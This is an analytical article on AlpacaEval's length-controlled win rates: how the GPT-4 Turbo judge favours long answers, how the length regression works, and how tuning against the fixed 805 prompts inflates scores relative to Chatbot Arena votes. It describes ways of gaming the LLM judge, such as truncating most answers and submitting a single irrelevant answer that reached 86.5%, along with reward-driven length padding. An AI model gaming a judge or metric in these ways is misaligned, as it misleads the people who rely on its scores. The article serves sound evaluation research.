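# Length-controlled win rates when models are optimised against a fixed public prompt set

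## Win rates, length control and fixed prompt sets

A length-controlled (LC) win rate is a score for chat models. A language model, the judge, compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under evaluation and one from a fixed baseline model, and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over a set of prompts. A statistical correction then removes the advantage that longer answers have with the judge, which gives the LC win rate. The prompt set is often public and the same for everyone, which makes models comparable but also lets developers tune a model against the prompts used to score it. After developers have optimised for the score for a while, it may no longer measure quality.

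### How AlpacaEval scores a model

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from a mostly Stanford group, is the standard example. Its prompt set has 805 instructions, most of them short. Their mean length is 165 characters, according to the *alpaca_eval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. A developer collects the model's answer to each instruction. The software pairs each answer with the baseline's stored answer, shuffles the order of the two because judges tend to favour whichever comes first, and asks the judge to pick the better one.

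In AlpacaEval 2.0, released in January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the stored baseline answers and also acts as the judge. Version 1 used GPT-4 as the judge and the older text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Version 2.0 also changed how verdicts are recorded, according to the copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page. The judge replies with a single token, and the software records that token's probability, so a comparison can score 0.55 or 0.9 where version 1 would have recorded a win.

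Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the win rate of a model m over a baseline b as

win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

where x is a prompt, z_m and z_b are the two answers, f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m, and E_x is the average over prompts. A baseline scores 50 against itself, and if the two models swap places the score becomes 100 minus what it was.

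The whole procedure costs less than $10 and takes about three minutes. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $242 to judge a single model on the same number of prompts. At AlpacaEval's price, a developer can score every training run. On its page in PyPI, the Python package index, the project recommends using the tool frequently during model development, so the normal use of AlpacaEval is to score models repeatedly on the same list of prompts. The page advises against relying on the tool for decisions such as whether to release a model.

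The instructions come from AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on learning from human feedback. Its developers wanted prompts like those people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, a small Stanford chat model, but couldn't publish the demo data because it was confidential. Instead, they pooled prompts from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 80 from Vicuna and 156 from Koala. They then compared the mixture with 200 real demo prompts. Across 11 systems, the win rates on the two sets correlated with r² = 0.97. This is good evidence that the mixture represents simple, single-turn requests to a 2023 demo, but weak evidence for other kinds of use. According to the README, the prompts may not represent advanced use of stronger models.

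The prompt list has also stayed the same. A comparison table in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) marks AlpacaEval's prompts as "Static" and those of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, as "Live".

### Length bias and how developers came to exploit it

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two answers beyond what the extra content justifies. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, version 1's GPT-4 judge picked the longer one 68% of the time, according to the PyPI page. The crowdworkers, who were paid and may have been hurried, picked it 64% of the time, so the judge favoured length only slightly more than people did. Length does predict people's choices, since a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority on 62.2% of comparisons, compared with 65.7% for a single human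 annotator.

Asking the same model for longer or shorter answers can change its win rate substantially. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to "Answer with as much detail as possible" and scored it against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked for concise answers instead, it fell to 22.9%.

Training can make a model's answers longer even when no prompt asks for length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores a model's answers and the model is trained to raise that score. They ran the procedure once with a learned reward model and once with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On a question-answering dataset, the usual reward gave a 58% win rate over the starting model and the length formula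 gave 56%. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 63% and 64%. A reward with no information about quality therefore reproduced nearly all of the apparent gain. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave win rates of only 48% and 52%, though those answers were even longer, so training for length evidently changed other things about the answers too.

When AlpacaEval introduced its length correction in March 2024, the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues call this consistent with developers having exploited the bias toward long answers. That seems right if "exploited" doesn't imply intent, since ordinary RLHF would have produced long answers anyway.

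Later training research shows that the raw win rate can rise while the length-controlled (LC) rate falls. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published before the correction existed, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers and train on the grades. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 20.44% between the first and third iterations. A later test of self-rewarding training, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), reports a raw gain of about 10% while the LC win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01%. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a related method, switching off the length penalty during training made answers longer, raised the raw rate and lowered the LC rate. The correction therefore does discount padding, and what else it discounts depends on the regression behind it.

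### The 805 prompts as a sample

The quantity of interest is μ, the expected win rate over all the prompts that users would send, and the 805 instructions are one sample for estimating it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats language-model tests generally this way, with the questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population and the score as an estimate of the population mean. This is elementary statistics, but the field has been slow to adopt it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, was still making the case for error bars in July 2026.

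The size of the sampling error follows in a few lines. Suppose each comparison is a win (1) or a loss (0), and the true probability of a win is p. One comparison then has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The mean of n independent comparisons has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

√(0.25 / 805) ≈ 0.0176, or 1.76 percentage points.

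A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 46.5% to 53.5%. This range is an upper limit for version 2.0, whose verdicts are probabilities between 0 and 1 and so vary less than outright wins and losses. Miller notes that the formula for binary scores gives too wide an interval in such cases. The difference may not be large, since Dubois and colleagues reported standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points for models near 50% in *AlpacaFarm*.

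Comparing two models needs more care, because both have errors. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.76 × √2, about 2.5 points. But both models answer the same prompts and tend to find the same ones hard, and Miller shows how to use this:

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. At r = 0.5 the standard error of the difference is back to 1.76 points, and two models near 50% need a gap of about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

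These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that the prompts are independent draws from what users send, which a mixture of five research datasets only approximates. The second is that the model does not depend on which 805 prompts were drawn. Developers violate the second assumption when they tune a model against these prompts, and no standard error computed from the 805 verdicts will reveal the violation.

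### Three ways of optimising against the list

The mildest way to optimise against a fixed prompt set is selection. A developer trains several versions of a model, or saves checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training), scores each on AlpacaEval and keeps the best. The best score is partly luck with these prompts. If ten checkpoints have identical true win rates near 50% and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error averages 1.54 standard errors, so the winner's score would overstate its true win rate by about 2.7 points. But checkpoints of one model are far from independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the overstatement drops to 1.9 points, and at 0.9 it is under one point. It also grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten to a hundred raises the average largest independent error only from 1.54 to about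 2.5 standard errors. Luck alone therefore can't explain a gain of twenty points. Selection also favours whatever the judge overrates, and gains from that are not limited in this way.

Developers can avoid selecting on AlpacaEval's 805 test prompts by choosing checkpoints on other prompts. Yuan and colleagues chose theirs on 253 separate validation prompts, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the judge. It is hard to tell from published results how often others do the same. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced SimPO, a widely compared method of preference tuning (training on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other). They call tuning the training settings crucial for every method they tested. Developers who use the AlpacaEval score to guide that tuning are selecting on the test prompts.

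A stronger way to raise the win rate is to train on similar prompts, with the same judge or a related one supplying the preferences. In the SimPO recipe, for example, the model writes five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public training collection. A separate reward model scores them, the highest and lowest become the preferred and rejected answers, and training widens the gap between the two. The training data need not include any test prompts. The model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and if the judge favours similar answers, the win rate goes up, whether or not people would like the answers better. Much of the improvement may still be real, because preference tuning is meant to teach a model to give answers that a reasonable judge likes.

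Contamination is training on the test prompts or near copies of them. AlpacaEval makes this easy to do, even by accident, because its prompts come from five published datasets and anyone can download the final list. The project also asks contributors to submit their model's answers and the judge's verdicts along with the score, according to the README copy at Ecosyste.ms. Outsiders can use this material to check results, but they could also use it to assemble preference pairs for all 805 prompts, labelled by the official judge, without paying for new comparisons. The maintainers rerun a model only on request and only for the top five places, and a rerun would not reveal what was in the training data.

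### Two gaps between the score and what people prefer

All three practices can raise a score without raising quality to match, and the excess can sit in two places. Write S for the measured win rate on the 805 prompts, μ for the judge's expected win rate on the prompts users would send, and H for the rate at which people would prefer the model's answers on those same prompts. Then

S − H = (S − μ) + (μ − H).

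For a model that nobody has tuned against the prompt list, the term S − μ consists of sampling error plus any mismatch between the pooled datasets and real use. Tuning adds a prompt shift, because the model becomes better on the scored prompts than on others and the 805 prompts stop representing what users send. Training on the test prompts produces this shift most directly, and selection produces a little of it.

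The term μ − H is about the judge. AlpacaFarm's simulated judge agreed with the human majority on 65% of comparisons and a held-out human annotator on 66%, which is reassuring for the kinds of answer in that check. Most of the project's human labels cover 22 models from the AlpacaFarm period, including LLaMA 7B, six OpenAI models and 13 products of early feedback-training methods. Optimisation produces answers unlike those, and for these the agreement figure is a guess. This is a judge shift. (AlpacaEval's rankings did later match those of Chatbot Arena's voters closely across 38 models, but a match in overall order does not establish that the judge is right about a model tuned to please it.)

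The AlpacaFarm experiments clearly show the judge shift. The starting model won 36.7% of comparisons against text-davinci-003 according to the simulated judge and 44% according to people. Dubois and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on preferences from the same pool of simulated annotators, using instructions separate from the 805 test prompts. Its win rate rose to 46.8% with the judge but was 43% with people. Since training had not used the test prompts, a fresh set would probably have shown the same false gain. The case is somewhat extreme because the researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, and a model trained on cleaner GPT-4 labels did reach 50% with people. Answers also grew much longer during training, so length may account for some of the ten-point gain with the judge.

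The two shifts call for different tests. Testing on new prompts with the old judge can reveal a prompt shift but not a judge shift. Detecting a judge shift requires human verdicts, or at least a judge with different biases. Length control addresses only the part of the judge's error that depends on answer length, and it doesn't show whether a model has seen the prompts before. So if a model's LC win rate rises after its developers tune against the 805 prompts, the gain matters only to the extent that it would hold on unseen prompts and people would notice it.

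## AlpacaEval in 2024: what the length correction removes and what it leaves

AlpacaEval adopted length-controlled (LC) win rates on 12 March 2024, ten weeks after releasing version 2.0, according to the project's page on PyPI. The software fits a regression to the judge's existing verdicts on a model and the lengths of the answers, so the correction needs no new answers or verdicts. It then uses the regression to compute what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

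Researchers still use this kind of correction in 2026. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference tuning, reports raw and LC win rates on the same 805 prompts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with a language model as judge. That procedure also leaves the answers and verdicts unchanged and changes only how they combine into a score.

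### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model m's answer to baseline b's on prompt x as

P(m preferred on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b · tanh(d_x / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where d_x is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns any number u into a probability. The number u is a log odds, measured in logits: 0 corresponds to 50%, −0.85 to 30% and 1 to 73%. The three terms add up on this scale.

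The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline. It is the same for every prompt.

The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. This difference is divided by the standard deviation s, so 20 extra characters count the same whether the baseline's answer is short or long. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gives tanh(1) = 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and a third adds almost nothing. The coefficient φ is the most that length can add or subtract for this model, in logits. LMSYS (2024) adds formatting features to a similar regression in its style control for Chatbot Arena, but divides the length difference by the combined length of the two answers.

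The instruction term allows for prompts on which the baseline is unusually weak or strong. γ_x measures how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients measure how closely a model's results follow that pattern. The term makes the estimates of the other terms more precise by explaining some of the variation between prompts, but it is not itself a correction.

To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the prompts:

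LC win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

Like the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate is symmetric, because swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term in the regression.

The difficulty numbers can't be estimated from one model's results, because there are 805 of them and only 805 verdicts per model. A regression could reproduce those verdicts exactly without explaining them. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate γ_x in a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1 for each. With 128 models, this regression uses about 103,000 verdicts. They then keep the γ_x values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

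Another drawback of separate fits is that the regression can detect a model's length effect only if the model's length advantage varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model's answers average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 250. The scaled difference d_x / s then lies between 2 and 6 on nearly every prompt, where tanh is between 0.96 and 1. The length term is almost constant, so it can't be separated from θ using the data. Dubois and colleagues penalise large values of φ (the truncation test below shows why), which would push most of the constant into θ and let the model keep much of its length advantage after the correction. Answer lengths probably vary more than this in practice.

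Each model also has a single φ for all 805 prompts, though extra length may help a lot with an essay question and not at all with a request for a date. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, argues that an adjustment learned from all examples together "need not be robust to new prompts". Its evidence comes from a related task, in which a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. An existing calibration method, fitted to all prompts together, cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.116 in absolute value, slightly more than the roughly 0.10 without calibration. The calibration had often overcorrected, so that shorter answers scored higher. This is only indirect evidence about AlpacaEval, whose regression adjusts verdicts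 and not rewards, but it shows that a length effect can nearly disappear across pooled answers and persist within prompts.

### Tests with prompting, rankings and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether asking for concise or detailed answers, which had changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate so much, still changed scores after the correction. They tested six models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the win rates in percent.

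| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Standard: raw | Standard: LC | Verbose: raw | Verbose: LC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
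| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Across the six models, the standard deviation of the three scores, relative to their size, fell from 25% to 10%. (The project's page on PyPI puts the fall at about 21% to 6%.)

The improvement is smaller for the other models. The gap between concise and verbose answers from the June 2023 GPT-4 fell from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Because the correction also raised these models' scores, the ratio between scores is a fairer measure than the gap. The June 2023 GPT-4's best score was 2.5 times its worst before the correction and 1.6 times after. But a developer could still raise a model's score through prompting alone. Claude 2.1 rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when asked for detail, which put it level with the June 2023 GPT-4's standard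 answers. Some of that gain may be real, since asking for detail can improve an answer's content as well as lengthen it.

The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. Before the correction, an open model built on Mistral that kept the best of 16 answers to each prompt had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The open model's answers averaged 2,616 characters and Opus's 1,388, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. After the correction, Opus had 40.4% and the open model 30.0%. Most leading models wrote shorter answers than the baseline, so the correction raised their win rates.

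Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings of 38 models with those of Chatbot Arena. The length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but a bootstrap test of the difference gave p = 0.07, so the rise could be due to chance.

A high rank correlation is also weak evidence that any single model is ranked correctly. Rank correlation across n models is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If 38 models were in perfect order except that one stood ten places too high, Σd² would be 10² for that model plus 1 for each of the ten it had displaced, or 110 in all, and the correlation would be 0.988. A developer could thus overfit one model enough to raise it ten places, and the leaderboard would still agree with Chatbot Arena better than the real one did.

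The last test in "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" was an attack on the correction. It cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for a set of mostly useless answers, but the LC win rate from a plain regression was 25.9%. In these data the short answers always lose and the answers of normal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes the penalty, even though the short answers would be worthless at any length.

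The remedy is regularisation, the penalty on large values of φ. It makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term as far as possible, and to length only after that. With the penalty, the truncated answers scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on ordinary models. The attack wouldn't have been worthwhile for GPT-4, because every version of it on their leaderboard scored at least 30% with its full answers. But the attack shows that a model can get a higher LC win rate by choosing which of its answers are short.

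None of these tests involved a model trained to raise the LC win rate. Few such models can have existed, since the paper's leaderboard dates from 19 March 2024, a week after AlpacaEval introduced the measure. Dubois and colleagues warn that a feature such as length may predict people's preferences at first but lose that value once developers optimise for the metric. The same could happen to any other feature the judge rewards, and the regression has no term for those features.

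### A worked example

A hypothetical model would win 30% of comparisons with the baseline at equal length, both on the 805 prompts and on new ones, so its log odds of winning are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. For simplicity, we ignore differences between prompts and assume that the regression estimates the length effect correctly.

Suppose the model starts to write longer answers. If φ is 0.6 and the answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 logits. The raw win rate is now

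logistic(−0.847 + 0.46) = 40.4%.

Setting the length term to zero brings it back to 30%, so the correction does its job.

Now suppose instead that the answers stay as long as the baseline's, and the developer tunes the model so that it gains 0.8 logits on the 805 prompts and nothing on any others. The raw win rate on the 805 is

logistic(−0.847 + 0.8) = 48.8%.

The length term was already zero, so the LC win rate is 48.8% too. On new prompts the model still wins 30%.

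| Change to the model | Raw win rate on the 805 | LC win rate on the 805 | Win rate on new prompts at equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Longer answers (+0.46 logits) | 40.4% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Gain on the 805 only (+0.8 logits) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 30.0% |
| Both | 60.2% | 48.8% | 30.0% |

The 0.8 logits is only an illustrative figure, and real gains of this kind may be much smaller.

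If the gain is about the same on every prompt, it raises the model term, θ, in the regression. If it is larger on prompts that are hard for the baseline, the instruction term absorbs part of it through ψ. The LC formula keeps both terms, so the gain stays in the score.

It might seem that a patchier gain would escape both terms. A developer could have trained on half of the list, for instance, with no relation between the chosen half and the difficulty of the prompts. The regression then fits individual prompts badly, but the average still comes out right. Leaving regularisation aside, the best-fitting value of θ satisfies

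Σ_x (y_x − q_x) = 0

where y_x is the judge's verdict on prompt x and q_x is the probability that the regression predicts. The average prediction therefore equals the average verdict, which is the raw win rate. If every answer is as long as the baseline's, the length term is zero throughout, and the LC win rate is the average of the very same predictions. So for answers of equal length the LC win rate is simply the raw win rate, whatever the model did to earn it.

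The result changes when tuning makes answers longer as well as better on the same prompts. The regression can't separate the effect of length from the rest of the improvement, so the correction may remove some of the gain. To keep all of it, a developer would hold the tuned answers close to the baseline's length. The truncation attack similarly left the good answers at about that length.

Updating the difficulty numbers wouldn't help either. If many developers tuned their models on the list and the maintainers then reran the joint regression, some of the shared gain might move from the models' θ values into γ_x, because the prompts would look easier for everyone to win. But the LC formula also includes γ_x, so that gain would still count toward the LC win rate.

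### Other biases of the judge

Length is only one of the features that sway a judge. According to the project's PyPI page, version 1's GPT-4 judge preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the crowdworkers, and the automatic judges gave more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy. A developer can add lists without adding length, and the LC win rate doesn't correct for that. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features, but someone has to identify and measure each one first.

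Judges may also favour answers from their own model or from related ones. Dubois and colleagues compared leaderboards judged by GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. All three judges ranked five models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first, which suggests that this bias is usually smaller than the differences between models. But the scores varied widely. Mistral Large scored 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. A stable order may be enough for a leaderboard of very different models, but a developer comparing two versions of one model is looking for differences of a few points, which a judge's preferences could easily produce.

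*Play Favorites* (2025) tested more directly whether controlling for length removes such favouritism. It used a regression that accounted for human ratings of the answers to estimate how much judges overrate answers from their own model and from models in the same family. Adding a length term for each judge barely changed the estimates. This was a weak test, because the link between length and the judges' ratings had already almost disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. Still, the result is consistent with the AlpacaEval formula, in which a bias that operates at equal length stays in the model term along with real quality.

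Errors of this kind can be very large. Researchers have obtained an LC win rate of 86.5% by giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, and they constructed that answer without using the 805 test prompts.

### Matched lengths and other corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones that users of AlpacaEval had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

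| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to concise and verbose prompting | Gain from the truncation attack (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing did badly under attack because a small group of prompts can make up half the score. If an attacker leaves 50 good answers that are slightly longer than the baseline's and win 90% of the time, and truncates the other 755 so that they win 1% of the time, the raw win rate is 6.5%, but the length-balanced score, which averages the two groups equally, is 45.5%. Length normalisation held up better than LC under the same attack. Dubois and colleagues preferred LC because it did better on the other two measures and its result still behaves like a win rate.

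All of these methods adjust the score after the judge has compared answers of unequal length. In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead make the lengths similar beforehand, using a method they call AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range.

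To test it, they scored several sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers and also collected human verdicts on them. One set was concise and one detailed. In another, each answer was the ordinary one pasted three times. The last set used a "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic. The table gives each set's win rate in percent, first against the usual baseline and then against references of matched length.

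| Answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Pasted three times | 0.9 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

Hu and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that the LC win rate is badly out of line with human preferences. They cite its differences from human verdicts, which are 24 points for the concise answers and 17 for the enhanced ones. But the people in the first column compared answers of different lengths, whereas the LC win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length. It is fairer to compare it with the verdicts of people who saw matched lengths, from which it differs by two to seven points. The judge with matched references is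 closer to those verdicts than the LC win rate on three of the four sets, but further away on the pasted answers.

The results show that length control can remove something people value. People preferred the enhanced answers to the ordinary ones two times out of three. They still preferred them 56% of the time when the references were of similar length, so length did not explain all of the advantage. The LC win rate gave the enhanced answers no credit. Longer answers often contain more information, and a regression that uses only the difference in length can't distinguish useful detail from padding. The correction worked well on pure padding. The pasted answers had a raw win rate of 12.7% and an LC win rate of 2.8%, which is close to the 0.9% from human judges. But if a model has learned to give fuller answers, the LC win rate may understate its improvement.

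Preference-tuning researchers have raised this possibility for their own models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes the low AlpacaEval 2.0 score of a model trained on GPT-4o preferences to the length correction, because the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. This is a conjecture, and 200 characters is only a tenth of the baseline's average answer length. If the correction is responsible, the model should have done better against the comparison model on raw win rate, which anyone with the verdicts for both models can check.

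The matched references also show that the LC formula assumes it makes no difference whether a length gap is closed by shortening the model's answer or lengthening the baseline's. The results may differ, because a 900-word answer may look good beside a 350-word baseline and poor beside a well-organised 900-word one. When Hu and colleagues scored their own reference sets with AlpacaEval, the LC win rate rose from 43.8% for the shortest answers to 54.3% for those of 600–800 words, then fell to 36.2% for the longest. This was an early sign that the regression can fail at extreme lengths.

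Better control of length would not remove the gain of 0.8 logits in the worked example. Length balancing leaves it in both groups of prompts, and length normalisation has nothing to adjust when the average lengths are equal. If a developer has tuned a model to beat the baseline's stored answers, matched references could remove some of that advantage by replacing those answers. But Hu and colleagues use the same 805 questions, so the model keeps whatever it has learned about answering them.

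No other correction based on the same material could do better. Suppose two models give identical answers to all 805 prompts and receive identical verdicts, each winning 48.8% of the comparisons, but on new prompts one still wins 48.8% and the other wins 30%. Any formula computed from the answer lengths, formatting and verdicts on the 805 prompts must give both models the same score. Telling them apart requires their answers to different prompts.

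## Preference-tuned models that take AlpacaEval as their target

Preference-tuning studies typically train a small open chat model and report how much its LC win rate on AlpacaEval has risen. The gains are often large. Chatbot Arena visitors have also voted on at least one of the tuned models, which makes it possible to estimate how much of its gain people notice.

### The LC win rate as the headline number

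In 2024, Meng and colleagues used their method, SimPO, to tune Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google chat model with nine billion parameters. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and they reported the higher figure in the paper's abstract. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is newer than the baseline, scored 55.0%.

Other researchers have used the LC win rate in the same way. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combined parts of several earlier methods and led with a rise from 22.92% to 51.66% for Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) still treats the LC win rate as the primary metric and reports 78.22% for the same Gemma model. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the baseline answers come from a late-2023 model, so by 2026 researchers were tuning models about two years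 old to beat an older one on an unchanged set of prompts.

All three methods are variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

−log logistic( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref is the same probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. Training lowers this quantity by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO minimises

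−log logistic( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − m )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and m is a margin by which the preferred answer has to lead. The original model has dropped out of the formula, and each log probability is now an average per token.

The averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Without averaging, training has to raise the probability of long preferred answers especially sharply to put them ahead of short rejected ones. Meng and colleagues found that the model then wrote longer and worse answers. With averaging, the tuned Gemma's answers averaged 1,833 characters, more than the original's 1,571 but fewer than the baseline's 2,049. The length correction raised its win rate from 65.9% to 72.4%, so padding is a poor explanation for the higher figure.

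### A 72% win rate compared with human votes

Meng and colleagues also entered the tuned Gemma in Chatbot Arena. The original model had ranked 36th, and by September 2024 the tuned one ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The votes came from people who typed their own prompts, so neither AlpacaEval's judge nor its prompt list could have inflated its ranking.

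Ranks are hard to compare with win rates, but ratings convert directly. The Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which replaced a running Elo system like the one in chess, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). On the Elo scale, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings.

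Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) reproduces the Arena's ratings of 12 June 2025. The table compares the win rates these ratings imply with the LC win rates that Meng and colleagues list. The ratings are matched to models by provider, licence, knowledge cutoff and number of votes, so the matches are very likely correct but not certain. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, has a rating of 1263.

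| Model | Arena rating | Implied win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | LC win rate on AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, tuned with SimPO | 1230 | 45.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1206 | 41.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1261 | 49.7% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1220 | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1165 | 36.3% | 26.0% |

Arena voters would prefer GPT-4 Turbo to the tuned Gemma model slightly more than half the time, but the Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval is nearly 75%. Tuning raised the length-controlled win rate by 21.3 points and the win rate implied by Arena votes by 3.4 points.

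Part of the gain was nevertheless real. The tuned model's rating is 24 points above the original's, and the 95% intervals extend only five or six points around the tuned model's rating and two or three around the original's. A 24-point gap means people would choose the tuned model over the original in 53.4% of comparisons. If the LC win rates were on the same scale, the figure would be 71.5%.

Human votes are noisier than a judge's verdicts, which shrinks differences on the Arena somewhat, but much too little to explain the gap. When LC win rates are converted to rating points using log-odds, Llama 3 70B and 8B differ by 70 points, compared with 55 on the Arena. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B differ by 45 points, compared with 41 on the Arena, and the two Gemma models differ by 160, compared with 24.

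Another difference is that the Arena ratings don't control for length. The leaderboard also gives ranks under style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. With it, the tuned Gemma moves from 85th to 82nd, the original from 103rd to 98th and GPT-4 Turbo from 72nd to 52nd. The tuned model still ranks above the original, but it probably falls further behind GPT-4 Turbo, which makes the 72.4% look like an even larger overestimate.

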